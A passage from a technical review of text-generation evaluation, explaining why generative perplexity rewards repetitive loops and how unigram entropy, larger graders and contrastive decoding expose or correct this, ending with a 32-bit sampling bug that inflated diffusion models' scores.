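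An early version of the data account, by Fu and colleagues in 2021, attributes repetition to words that many other words lead to. A word's inflow is the sum, over all possible preceding words, of the probability that it comes next. A text tends to keep returning to words with high inflow, from which it can take the same path as before. The derivation assumes that each word depends only on the one before it. Xu and colleagues object that self-reinforcement contradicts this assumption, because a token's probability depends on how often the whole sentence has appeared.

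To test the data account, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the training texts of five datasets by how repetitive they were, divided each dataset into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. The parts may also have differed in other ways, since repetitive articles tend to cover particular subjects.

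Li and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem by using the full dataset. During training, they randomly hid repeated sequences from the model's attention, so it couldn't use them to predict later tokens. For comparison, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens hidden. They measured repetition with REP-4, the share of four-token sequences in a text that have already appeared in it.

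| Training on WikiText-103 | REP-4 of greedy output | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.64% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 22.66% | 23.50 |
| Repeated tokens hidden | 2.14% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 0.28% | |

Hiding repeated tokens almost eliminated the loops, and the results on legal texts and web pages were similar. But the model also became worse at predicting human text, which suggests that copying helps it predict well. To find out where copying helps, Li and colleagues classified 300 repetitions in WikiText-103. Almost half were grammatical, such as articles and conjunctions. About a quarter were words tied to the subject of the text, and another quarter were fixed expressions like "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence, only the subject words became noticeably less likely. Learning that a subject word will probably return therefore improves a model's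 predictions, but it also leads the model to assign high probability to a looping sentence.

Li and colleagues also argue that repetition in the training text underlies several rival explanations. Fu and colleagues had reduced loops by merging pairs of high-inflow words into single units. When Li and colleagues merged only the pairs that also repeated within a sentence, the benefit was about the same (a REP-4 of 27.1%, against 28.4% for merging all of them). Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse, at 37.6%.

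Penalising repetition in training needn't make a model worse at predicting human text. Xu and colleagues trained a model on artificial texts, each made of one repeated sentence, to lower the sentence's probability with each copy. After this training, the probability of a repeated sentence fell with further copies instead of rising. REP-4 fell from 44.2% to 22.0%, and perplexity on human text improved from 25.7 to 24.3. When Li and colleagues applied this method in their own setup, REP-4 fell only from 32.6% to 28.3%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, Xu and colleagues' result shows that a good language model doesn't have to assign high probability to loops, though GPT-2 Large had no such training.

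The two accounts are compatible. Hiding repeated tokens during training changes the data, but it also removes the examples from which a network could learn to copy, and it may have kept induction heads from forming properly. In another 2026 study, Aoyama and Wilcox found that how often pairs of tokens recur in the training text determines whether induction heads form at all. The network account describes what happens inside a frozen grader when it scores a text, and the data account explains how training produced that behavior.

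### A comparison of 17 models

Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 models they had trained themselves. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models that different groups had trained. The test, from September 2026, starts with two random tokens, adds the model's most likely next token, drops the oldest token and repeats. Sometimes the model ends up predicting the same token forever, such as a line break. Vera Zúñiga ran each model from 96 random starts and counted how many ended this way.

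In eight of the 17 models, at least 30% of the starts ended in such a token, and most of those ended in the same one. If the training text alone determined this behaviour, models trained on the same text should agree. Several families of models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, so comparing them could test this. Among them, Pythia and GPT-Neo are transformers, while RWKV and Mamba use other designs.

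| Model, trained on The Pile | Parameters | Starts that end in a token repeated forever | Starts that end at the most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5% | 46% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 0% | 47% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% | 57% |

The models behaved differently, and the difference between the two transformer families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, held from the smallest to the largest versions tested. Training text and model size don't explain it, and neither does the transformer design, which both families share. The models were more alike in which token they reached. Pythia and RWKV both reached the line break in almost half of their runs, but only Pythia stayed there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token a model reaches, and that something in the network determines whether it stays there.

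The census also tested the inflow account. In only one of the 13 models did the endpoint have unusually high inflow compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency. The endpoints of 12 models ranked in the top tenth of all tokens by inflow, but frequent tokens have high inflow anyway. These results agree with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that inflow matters mainly through repetition.

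The census can't settle the wider dispute. It compares finished models, so it can't overturn an experiment that changed the training data and measured the result. Besides their design, the families also differ in other ways, such as how they split text into tokens and the order of their training data. Only one of the families trained on The Pile showed the effect, so the contrast could be specific to that collection. A version of Pythia trained on The Pile with most duplicate documents removed behaved almost the same as the original (43% against 46%), but it was trained on part of the smaller collection twice, which reintroduced some repetition.

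The census's two-token window is its main limitation as evidence about generative perplexity. A grader scores each token with up to 1,023 tokens before it, while the census leaves almost no earlier text to copy from. In a companion study by the same author, the share of runs that ended in an endlessly repeated token fell to zero in four of six models once the window grew to 16 tokens. The census therefore shows how networks differ in continuing a fragment, but provides little evidence about how a grader scores a long text with a repeated passage.

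### The copying discount

The effect of copying on a text's score follows from the definition of perplexity. Suppose a text has two halves of equal length, and their perplexities are P₁ and P₂, each measured with all the preceding text available. The average cost per token of the whole text is the mean of the two halves' averages:

log(perplexity) = (log P₁ + log P₂) / 2

Exponentiating both sides gives the square root of the product:

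perplexity = √(P₁ × P₂)

Suppose the first half of a text is ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, and the second half is an exact copy that the grader predicts with a perplexity of 1.1. The whole text then has a perplexity of √(20 × 1.1), or about 4.7, compared with 20 if the second half were new prose as hard to predict as the first. The result is well below the arithmetic mean of 10.6 because perplexity averages logarithms, which gives the very low value more influence.

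This is close to what Jiang and colleagues measured when they repeated human passages after 511 tokens and got a perplexity of 4.63. Perplexity can't be below 1, so the first half of those texts had a perplexity of at most 4.63², or 21.4. If it was between 15 and 20, which is plausible for human prose of that length, the copied half had a perplexity between about 1.4 and 1.1. This means GPT-2 Large gave each copied token a probability of roughly 70% to 93% on average.

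The same rule covers copies of any length. If a fraction f of the tokens is copied, the perplexity is P₁ to the power 1 − f, times P₂ to the power f. With 20 for new text and 1.1 for copied text:

| Share of the text that is copied | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 |
| 10% | 15.0 |
| 25% | 9.7 |
| 50% | 4.7 |
| 75% (four copies of one passage) | 2.3 |
| 90% (ten copies) | 1.5 |

Even a text that is one-tenth copied scores 25% lower, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar generators. The last row of the table matches the 1.50 that Holtzman and colleagues measured for greedy decoding, although their texts weren't built this way. The table assumes that every copy is equally easy to predict, but later copies are usually easier than the first, so long loops can score even lower.

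Repetition makes a passage easier to predict only if the earlier copy is still in the model's context window. With GPT-2 Large, it doesn't help when the passage returns after more than 1,024 tokens, or when it appears once in each of two separate texts.

Even nonsense can score well if it is repeated. Suppose a passage has a perplexity of 1,000 the first time and 2 on each later copy. The same passage written four times in a row would have a perplexity of 9.5, well below the 15 to 17 that human text gets from the same kind of grader.

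## Which failures do small models share, and does a larger grader help?

Small language models fall into loops, overuse stock phrases, use a narrow vocabulary and drift off topic. GPT-2 Large is itself a small model, so it may give good scores to text with the same weaknesses. A larger grader corrects part of this, but even one with 70 billion parameters rewards repetition.

### Loops, stock phrases, few words and drift

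*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) shows a loop that varies slightly each time. Given the opening of an article about Headlam, an Australian air force officer, a model placed him in an American airborne division. It then wrote that he received a Silver Star, a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart, each "for his actions in the Battle of the Bulge", before starting the list again.

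Li and colleagues, who hid repeated tokens during training, give an example of generated text with a narrow vocabulary. The human passage explains how to tell the ranks of generals apart by the buttons on their overcoats. Given the opening of that passage, a GPT-2 model wrote twice that the Army was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict, then began another sentence about that role.

Stock phrases are harder to spot because each one reads well. In a sample from *Self-conditioned Embedding Diffusion for Text Generation* (Strudel, Tallec and colleagues, 2022), an autoregressive model with roughly 400 million parameters described the beaver as "usually seen in big numbers" and "quite docile", phrases that would fit many other animals.

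Topic drift happens when the generator samples an unlucky token and continues from there. Li, Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) the start of an article about a 1991 Sonic the Hedgehog video game. The continuation turned into an email and ended as a message to a singer about the music charts.

Generative perplexity doesn't directly reward drift, but it barely penalises it. After a change of subject, each sentence can again be easy to predict from the one before. If the change adds 10 nats to the total loss of a 1,024-token text, perplexity rises by only about 1%.

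### Why a weak model falls back on frequent tokens

A model that can't distinguish two contexts makes the same prediction in both. Its average loss is lowest when that prediction gives each token a probability equal to how often it comes next across the two contexts combined.

Suppose the training text names the capital of France nine times as often as the capital of Peru, and a model can't distinguish the two contexts. Its best prediction is "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Lima" with probability 0.1, whichever country the text mentions. If it generates text by always picking the most likely token, it will write that the capital of Peru is Paris. When used as a grader, it assigns a loss of 0.11 nats to this mistake and 2.30 nats to the correct answer. A model that can tell the countries apart would assign the lower loss to the correct answer.

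A model that ignores context does best by giving every token its overall frequency, so "the" and the comma are always among its top predictions. Real small models use context much better than this, but where they miss a distinction, their predictions shift toward common tokens. A grader that misses the same distinction gives the resulting text a low perplexity.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues observe that large and small models often both assign the highest probability to a repeated token. The large model tends to give that token a lower probability than the small model does, which leaves a useful amount for other good continuations.

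### Contrastive decoding

Li, Holtzman and colleagues turned this difference into a method for writing better text, called contrastive decoding. It runs a large and a small model side by side and scores each possible next token by

score = log p_large(token | earlier text) − log p_small(token | earlier text)

Contrastive decoding favors tokens that the large model assigns a much higher probability than the small one does. In one of the paper's examples, about a person born in Hawaii, the large model gave high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text had already used. It gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but contrastive decoding chose "1961" because the small model gave it a far lower probability.

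The difference alone is unreliable when both models give a token a very low or very high probability. In the same example, the large model gave the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so "NetMessage" had the highest score of all, 10.6. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the correct completion scores almost zero.

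The method fixes both problems with an extra rule: it considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top choice under the large model. This excludes "NetMessage" and leaves "orn" as the only candidate after "unic".

To test the method, the team gave models the first 32 words of a passage and had them generate 256 more tokens. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia articles, with GPT-2 Medium as the grader. The last column is MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

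| How GPT-2 XL chose the next token | REP-4 | Perplexity under GPT-2 Medium | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 71.8% | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| Sampling from the top 10 tokens | 5.0% | 12.8 | 0.76 |
| Sampling from the top 50 tokens | 1.8% | 20.0 | 0.79 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.4% | 24.7 | 0.92 |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability (nucleus sampling) | 1.1% | 34.4 | 0.87 |

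By perplexity alone, the loops rank first of the five, although they are the least like human text. Contrastive decoding, the most like human text, ranks fourth. Across all the models and kinds of text tested, human raters found it more coherent than nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse, and more fluent 1.4 times as often. But for stories by GPT-2 XL, raters preferred nucleus sampling for fluency 49% of the time and contrastive decoding 40%.

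The choice of small model also shows which failures models share. When the team used the same model in both roles, the scores cancelled and the loops returned. With a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, as the small model, similarity to human text was only 0.73, because a trigram model makes too many mistakes that the large model doesn't. Similarity reached 0.93 when GPT-2 Small was paired with GPT-J, a larger model from a different organisation with different training data. Small neural models therefore seem to share weaknesses even when their makers and training data differ, which matters when GPT-2 Large grades another group's generator.

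The method works only on tasks where the most likely text is bad. In summarisation, both models' most likely outputs are already good, and subtracting a small model's scores made the summaries worse.

Later researchers kept the comparison between the two models but changed how much the small model affects the result. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) adds a temperature for the small model to the original formula. A low temperature concentrates the small model's probability on its most likely tokens, so the subtraction penalises them more. At a very high temperature, all tokens become almost equally probable under the small model, and the method picks the large model's most likely token, even when that token continues a loop.

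O'Brien and Lewis revised the formula in 2023. *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023), which also counts invented facts among the failures that are worse in small models, gives their version as

score = (1 + β) × Y_large − β × Y_small

Here Y is a model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability, and β sets the strength of the contrast. The right-hand side equals Y_large + β × (Y_large − Y_small), so the large model's score always contributes. An easy token like "orn" therefore keeps its high score even though the two models agree on it.

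### How repetition changes with model size

Li and colleagues tested whether scaling up stops models from repeating themselves, using OPT, a family of models that share a design and differ in size. They generated text by always choosing the most likely next token, then measured how often pairs of tokens recurred. Repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The largest model, with 66 billion, still repeated itself heavily.

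The contrastive decoding experiments fit this pattern. On Wikipedia articles, REP-4 was 66.0% for OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and 65.5% for OPT with 13 billion. OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 Davinci repeated less than GPT-2 XL, at 40% against 71%, but 40% is still far above the 0.28% that Li and colleagues measured in human text.

A model's training data can matter more than its size. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on different collections of instructions and answers. Training on Alpaca, a collection with little repetition, lowered the model's REP-4 from 38.5% to 8.9%. Training on a collection built from WikiText-103, with almost twice as many repeated pairs, lowered it only to 36.8%.

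Shrinking an existing model makes loops more common. Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model, removing parts of it, and then fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. They counted a text as repetitive if repeated segments made up most of it.

| Llama model | Repetitive texts, nucleus sampling | Repetitive texts, likeliest token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Pruned in width | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Pruned in depth | 15.4% | 63.7% |

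They point out that this can happen even when perplexity on human text and accuracy on tests hardly change. Their explanation is that a pruned model lacks the capacity to match all the original's predictions. Some probability leaks to tokens that the original had almost ruled out, and these can lead into a loop. Elsewhere, several good continuations that the original found about equally likely collapse into one, which makes it harder to leave. In nucleus sampling, the chance of staying in a loop for one more token is

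chance of staying = a / (a + e)

where a is the probability on tokens that continue the loop and e is the probability on tokens that leave it, counting only tokens that the sampler can choose. With a = 0.60 and e = 0.30, the chance is 0.67. If pruning changes these to 0.85 and 0.05, it rises to 0.94, and loops last much longer.

Loops still occur in recent small models. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a practical problem for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters that transcribe scanned pages, because a looping model keeps running until it reaches its length limit. Training models on pairs of outputs in which the rejected one was a loop cut the rate of these failures by up to 87.6%. The finished 3-billion-parameter model looped 0.20% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 0.40%, so after suitable training the smaller model was no worse.

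These experiments measure what models write, and only indirectly how they would grade text. But if a model rarely leaves a loop, it also gives that loop a low loss when grading it. Graders are usually pretrained models without the later training that reduced loops here.

### Trying larger graders

Strudel and colleagues graded text with an autoregressive model of 70 billion parameters, almost a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Large. They gave their diffusion models and several autoregressive models 128 tokens of web text and had them write the next 128. They used nucleus sampling for the autoregressive models, while the diffusion models used guidance, which pushes each prediction further from what the model would write without the given text.

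Moderate nucleus sampling and guidance improved the samples. But when nucleus sampling kept less than 80% of the probability, or the guidance scale rose above 4, the samples became very repetitive and the 70-billion-parameter grader gave them even better scores. Strudel and colleagues state that autoregressive models give repetitive snippets a very low loss, so they reported unigram entropy alongside the score.

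The large grader's scores also differed from human judgments on text without obvious loops. The diffusion models did better on score and entropy together than autoregressive models of similar size. But when six colleagues compared pairs of samples, they chose the larger diffusion model over its autoregressive counterpart 38% of the time when both continued a given text, and 44% when both wrote without a prompt. The test was small, with 20 pairs per comparison.

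Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, scored the same texts with GPT-2 Large and with Qwen3-8B-Base, a model about ten times as large. They took the texts from MDLM and from DiDi-Instruct, a diffusion model trained to write in fewer steps. They tested four step counts, each with the standard sampler and with a sharpened one that favours likelier tokens, and used 40 texts per model in each case.

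The graders ranked the results almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. Both gave MDLM a higher perplexity than DiDi-Instruct in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. A third model, gpt-oss-120b, read the texts in groups of eight, without labels showing which generator had written them, and rated their quality from 0 to 10. It rated MDLM higher in seven comparisons and the two equal in one.

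| Steps | MDLM's perplexity relative to DiDi-Instruct's, standard sampler | MDLM's lead in rated quality, standard sampler | Relative perplexity, sharpened sampler | MDLM's lead in rated quality, sharpened sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.58 times | 0.00 | 2.33 times | 1.19 |
| 64 | 3.78 times | 0.20 | 2.19 times | 0.41 |
| 256 | 3.49 times | 1.50 | 1.76 times | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | 3.31 times | 0.77 | 1.48 times | 1.06 |

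Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeats whole chunks of sensible sentences, which would lower its perplexity under both graders. They saw this when reading the texts and did not measure its effect. The disagreement persisted when they scored only the first document in each output, and when they measured loss per byte to allow for the graders' different tokens.

The quality ratings come from another language model, and Amin and colleagues say that fuller checks against human readers would be valuable. The experiment therefore can't prove that MDLM writes better, but it does show that replacing GPT-2 Large with an 8-billion-parameter model would not have changed the conclusion.

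A larger grader can make a difference when the generators are closer in quality and none has collapsed. Sakurai, Pynadath and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion*, scored nine diffusion models with GPT-2 Large and with Llama 2. All nine had a unigram entropy close to that of human text. These are some of the results at 1,024 steps, along with an autoregressive model for comparison:

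| Generator | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Perplexity under Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 22.8 | 16.0 |
| Simplax, the team's own model | 52.6 | 29.8 |
| MDLM | 55.1 | 33.9 |
| LangFlow | 68.3 | 28.2 |
| Duo | 88.2 | 49.5 |

LangFlow rose from fifth of the nine under GPT-2 Large to second under Llama 2, and MDLM fell from third to fifth. The rank correlation between the two graders is 0.88, so the order of models with close GPT-2 Large scores can depend on the choice of grader. All the scores fell under Llama 2, partly because it has a smaller vocabulary and tends to split text into more tokens. A text with a total negative log-likelihood of 2,900 nats has a perplexity of 17.0 if it has 1,024 tokens, and 12.5 if it has 1,150.

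In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used OLMo2-13B to grade text from models they had steered toward a subject such as carrots. Some steered models just repeated the subject. Of the five texts the paper shows with scores, the one that keeps repeating that carrots are carrot had the lowest perplexity, 4.29. Two very plain sentences about carrots as a source of vitamins came next, at 5.15. A more elaborate sentence about a rabbit that dreamed of the sun scored 17.47, and the short question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31.

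Macocco and colleagues then compared average perplexity with a 32-billion-parameter model's ratings of fluency across 48 combinations of model and steering method. The rank correlation was zero. For the share of distinct words in each text, it was 0.81, partly because the rating model's instructions gave repetition as an example of poor fluency. The ratings did agree fairly well with human ones, and the researchers still consider perplexity potentially useful for comparing models.

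### What a better grader can correct

A grader that distinguishes more contexts would stop rating "Paris" above "Lima" as the capital of Peru, and it would put less probability on stock phrases where a more specific word fits. Repetition is different, because a larger model also predicts it better. Li, Holtzman and colleagues report the large model's average log-probability for three kinds of text and the contrast between the large and small models. Subtracting the contrast from the large model's figure gives the small model's, which may have been computed at a lowered temperature because the method allows it.

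| Text | Loss per token, large model | Loss per token, small model |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Human | 3.20 | 3.82 |
| Sampled | 2.93 | 3.52 |

Repetitive text has a loss 2.82 nats per token lower than human text under the small model and 2.41 lower under the large model, so the larger model removes only about 15% of the advantage. Even under the large model, repetitive text has a perplexity of 2.2, compared with 24.5 for human text. Human text ranks first only when scored by the contrast between the two models, which is 0.62 nats per token for human text and 0.21 for repetitive text.

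Even a perfect model of human writing would give repetition a good score. Xu and colleagues found that about 0.02% of sentences in WikiText-103 directly repeat the one before. A grader that predicted repeats at exactly this rate would give a repeated sentence a total loss of −log 0.0002, or 8.5 nats. A new 20-token sentence at 2.7 nats per token has a total loss of 54 nats, so repeating the last sentence scores much better than writing a new one, even though people almost never do it. If every further copy also added 8.5 nats, a long loop of a 20-token sentence would have a perplexity of about 1.5.

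An exact repeat of the last sentence is easier to predict than a new sentence, because there is only one way to repeat it and an enormous number of possible new sentences. This is true however good the grader is. A larger grader may even give good scores to some repetition that GPT-2 Large does not detect, because most recent models can process far more than GPT-2 Large's 1,024 tokens at a time, so they can use copies from much earlier in a long text.

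## What does unigram entropy measure, and how does it expose collapse?

Unigram entropy measures how varied the tokens within a single text are. It is computed from token counts, without a language model, so it doesn't depend on how well a grading model predicts repeated text. A text that cycles through a few tokens has low unigram entropy, however good its generative perplexity is.

### Counting tokens

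To compute the measure, one counts how often each token occurs in a text and divides by the length of the text. This gives each token w a share p(w). The entropy is

H = −Σ p(w) × log p(w)

where the sum runs over the different tokens in the text. Researchers then average H over all the texts from a generator.

Take "the cat sat on the mat", with each word as one token:

| Token | Count | Share | Contribution in nats |
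|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0.333 | 0.366 |
| cat | 1 | 0.167 | 0.299 |
| sat | 1 | 0.167 | 0.299 |
| on | 1 | 0.167 | 0.299 |
| mat | 1 | 0.167 | 0.299 |

The total is 1.56 nats. If a text repeats the sentence 170 times, every count grows by the same factor, so the shares and the entropy stay the same. The order of the tokens makes no difference either, so "mat the on sat cat the" also has an entropy of 1.56.

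Exponentiating the entropy gives the number of equally common tokens that would produce the same value:

| Text | Unigram entropy | Equivalent number of equally common tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token repeated | 0 | 1 |
| "the cat sat on the mat", repeated any number of times | 1.56 | 4.8 |
| Average human text from OpenWebText | 5.43 | 228 |
| 1,024 different tokens | 6.93 | 1,024 |

Human text falls well short of the maximum because it keeps reusing words like "the" and punctuation marks.

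Joint entropy is a different quantity. A generator that always writes the same varied text has zero joint entropy but high unigram entropy.

### The human range and the cut-off of 5

Pynadath and colleagues measured the entropy of texts in the OpenWebText validation set. The mean, 5.43, was below the median, 5.47, which suggests that a minority of human texts have much lower entropy than the rest. The middle half of the texts lay between 5.37 and 5.55, and one standard deviation either side of the mean covered 5.21 to 5.66. Franca and Tong found a similar average, 5.48, for 1,024-token texts from the training set.

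Researchers often treat an average unigram entropy below 5 as a sign of collapse. Amin and colleagues used this cut-off to choose sampling settings for MDLM. *RangeSWA* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating longer texts with diffusion models, flags any setting that falls below it. The cut-off is a convention, and it lies about two standard deviations below the mean of individual human texts.

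A cut-off of 5 is lenient for an average over many texts. An entropy of 5.2 is unremarkable for a single human text. But if individual texts have a standard deviation of about 0.22, the average of 1,000 human texts would vary by only about 0.007 between samples. A generator that averages 5.2 over 1,000 texts is therefore clearly less varied than human writing, but still passes. All 12 trained generators that Franca and Tong tested on OpenWebText pass, with averages from 5.18 to 5.64.

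An average can also hide a few very bad texts. If 5% of a generator's texts had an entropy of 1 and the others averaged 5.43, the overall average would be 5.21. Almost a tenth of the texts could collapse this badly before the average fell below 5. Counting the texts that fall below a limit would reveal them.

### Why short loops always have low entropy

Suppose a text consists of one block of b tokens repeated over and over. It contains at most b different tokens. Entropy is highest when all of them are equally common, so that each has a share of 1/b, and in that case

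H = −b × (1/b) × log(1/b) = log b

No exact loop of b tokens can have an entropy above log b, whichever tokens it contains.

| Length of the repeated block, in tokens | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.30 |
| 50 | 3.91 |
| 100 | 4.61 |
| 148 | 5.00 |
| 228 | 5.43 |

A repeating block of up to 148 tokens therefore has entropy below the cut-off of 5, and one of up to 228 tokens has entropy below the human mean. Longer blocks can repeat while the entropy stays normal.

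Loops of ordinary prose have lower entropy than these limits because the repeated block itself reuses common words. Franca and Tong report an average of 4.33 for 128-token human texts from LM1B, where the limit is 4.85. Repeating a text with an entropy of 4.33 eight times would leave its entropy unchanged. Loops of prose should therefore also fall below 5 when the repeated block is somewhat longer than 148 tokens.

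Guo and colleagues provide examples of severe collapse. They tested ELF, a family of continuous diffusion models trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, on texts up to eight times as long. They generated 1,000 texts per setting and graded them with GPT-2 Large. These are results without any correction for the extra length:

| Model | Text length in tokens | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
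| ELF-B | 1,024 | 24.42 | 5.15 |
| ELF-B | 2,048 | 21.10 | 4.97 |
| ELF-B | 4,096 | 3.49 | 1.91 |
| ELF-B | 8,192 | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| ELF-L, a larger version | 8,192 | 39.93 | 3.49 |

ELF-B's perplexity improves as its texts get longer, but at 8,192 tokens the texts are only as varied as one that uses two or three tokens equally often. Their perplexity of 1.36 is suspicious even without the entropy, because it is far below any human score. ELF-L's failure is harder to detect, because its perplexity of 39.93 would look normal for a small diffusion model and only the entropy shows the problem.

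### When two entropy figures are comparable

Researchers compute unigram entropy in several ways, and a limit of 5 makes sense for only some of them.

The most important choice is whether to count tokens within each text or across all texts. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 texts, each repeating a single token that no other text uses. The entropy within each text is 0, but the entropy of the pooled tokens is log 1,000, or 6.91, which is higher than the average for individual human texts. Pooling can therefore hide the loops that the measure is meant to reveal.

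Two early papers on text diffusion must have used a pooled count, because they report entropies too high for a single text. Strudel and colleagues used 128-token texts, each of which can have an entropy of at most 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. They report 6.70 for human text, which is above the limit in nats, and 7.47 for one of their models, which is above both. *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* reports 7.18 for human text in 64-token sequences, where the limit is 4.16 nats, or 6 bits. These figures can't be compared with the OpenWebText mean of 5.43.

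The unit also matters. Most papers use nats, but *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* uses bits. The human mean of 5.43 nats is 7.83 bits. An entropy of 5.4 bits would be only 3.7 nats, far below the human range.

Different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give different entropies for the same text. In an extreme case, a tokenizer that splits text into single letters would have only 27 tokens (26 letters and a space), so no text could have an entropy above log 27, or 3.30 nats. Researchers can compare generators fairly by splitting all their output with the same tokenizer, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Unifusion* with GPT-2's tokenizer.

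Longer texts normally have higher entropy because they use more distinct words. With the *RangeSWA* method, which largely prevented the collapse in ELF-L, average entropy rose from 5.29 at 1,024 tokens to 5.68 at 2,048, 6.05 at 4,096 and 6.36 at 8,192. A cut-off of 5 is therefore very lenient for long texts, but it is useless for 128-token texts because even one with no repeated tokens would fail. Guo and colleagues apply the cut-off at every length, but compare methods only at the same length.

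Differences in text length can make entropy comparisons misleading. In *Unifusion*, the small model has an entropy of 5.26 and the medium one 5.67, but the small model wrote 512 tokens and the medium one 1,024, so some of the difference probably comes from length. *Beyond Masks*, whose model inserts and deletes tokens as it writes, reports the length of the generated texts alongside their entropy.

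### How researchers came to report both scores

In 2022, Strudel and colleagues added unigram entropy to their evaluation to catch repetitive text that got good scores from their grader. They aimed to match the entropy of human text and considered any value above or below it a sign of a badly fitted model.

Their comparison of three designs shows why a target is more useful than a minimum. All three models received their own previous prediction as an extra input at each step, but they represented tokens as numbers in different ways. The entropies are pooled, and the grader's loss is in nats per token.

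| How the model represented tokens | Unigram entropy | Grader's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of bits | 7.47 | 6.05 |
| Random vectors | 6.86 | 5.31 |
| Vectors from a pretrained model | 6.77 | 4.57 |
| Human text | 6.70 | 1.81 |

The worst model had the highest entropy, and entropy fell toward the human value as the text improved. The team tried training the token vectors with the rest of the model, but kept them fixed because joint training was unstable and could lower entropy.

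They found the two scores reliable enough to guide development but still asked colleagues to compare samples. The raters preferred the larger diffusion model to the smaller one 63% of the time, which agreed with the grader. Their preference for the autoregressive model of similar size did not. According to the paper, both measures can be gamed, and "long enough repetitions can fool even entropy".

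*Continuous diffusion for categorical data*, also from 2022, credits the pair of measures to Strudel and colleagues and to an earlier paper by Savinov and colleagues. Its researchers relied heavily on the grader's score to choose settings, but trusted it only while entropy stayed high. Their experiments with sampling settings show why. Lowering the score temperature pushes the model toward likelier text, and strengthening guidance makes it follow the given text more closely.

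| Source of the text | Grader's loss, nats per token | Unigram entropy, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 3.39 | 7.18 |
| Model, default settings | 4.39 | 7.24 |
| Model, score temperature 0.8 | 3.38 | 7.01 |
| Model, score temperature 0.5 | 2.83 | 6.56 |
| Model, guidance scale 16 | 3.58 | 7.10 |

At a score temperature of 0.5, the model's samples had a much lower loss than human text, but their entropy was 0.68 below the default, so they were also clearly less varied. The effect of guidance was harder to judge. The researchers noticed many repeated phrases in samples with strong guidance, but at the highest setting the entropy was only 0.08 below the human value. Pooling the samples may partly explain this, because different texts can repeat different phrases.

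By 2026, papers commonly reported entropy alongside perplexity. For its graphs, *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II* picks the version of each new sampler whose entropy is closest to the ordinary sampler's, and breaks ties by choosing the lowest perplexity. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (Miele, Qin and colleagues, 2026) prints the entropy in brackets beside each perplexity.

### How 32-bit random numbers flattered masked diffusion models

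In the best-known case of entropy exposing a misleading perplexity, several groups had reported that masked diffusion models could beat autoregressive models on generative perplexity if they took enough steps. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, found that this advantage came from a small numerical error in how the computer drew random tokens.

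They ran two such models, SEDD and MDLM, with the original code. The models' perplexity dropped below that of a comparable autoregressive model at about 2,000 steps and below 15 near 50,000 steps. However, their entropy was lower than the autoregressive model's throughout and kept falling as the steps increased. In one short passage SEDD generated with 50,000 steps, about half the words are "lane". Its entropy, calculated over words, is about 1.7 nats, less than half what it would be if every word were different. NVIDIA's blog post about the research describes another sample, in which "I bet!" and "I said" keep recurring.

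In theory, more steps should make the samples more faithful to the model. They shouldn't make the text less varied. Zheng and colleagues therefore suspected the code, and found the cause in a standard method for picking a token at random:

1. For each possible token, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. It converts this to g = −log(−log u), which is large only when u is very close to 1.
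3. It adds g to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

A token with a very low probability needs a very large g to be chosen. But the largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.99999994, so g can't exceed 16.6. With 64-bit numbers, the limit is 36.7, which is high enough to make no practical difference.

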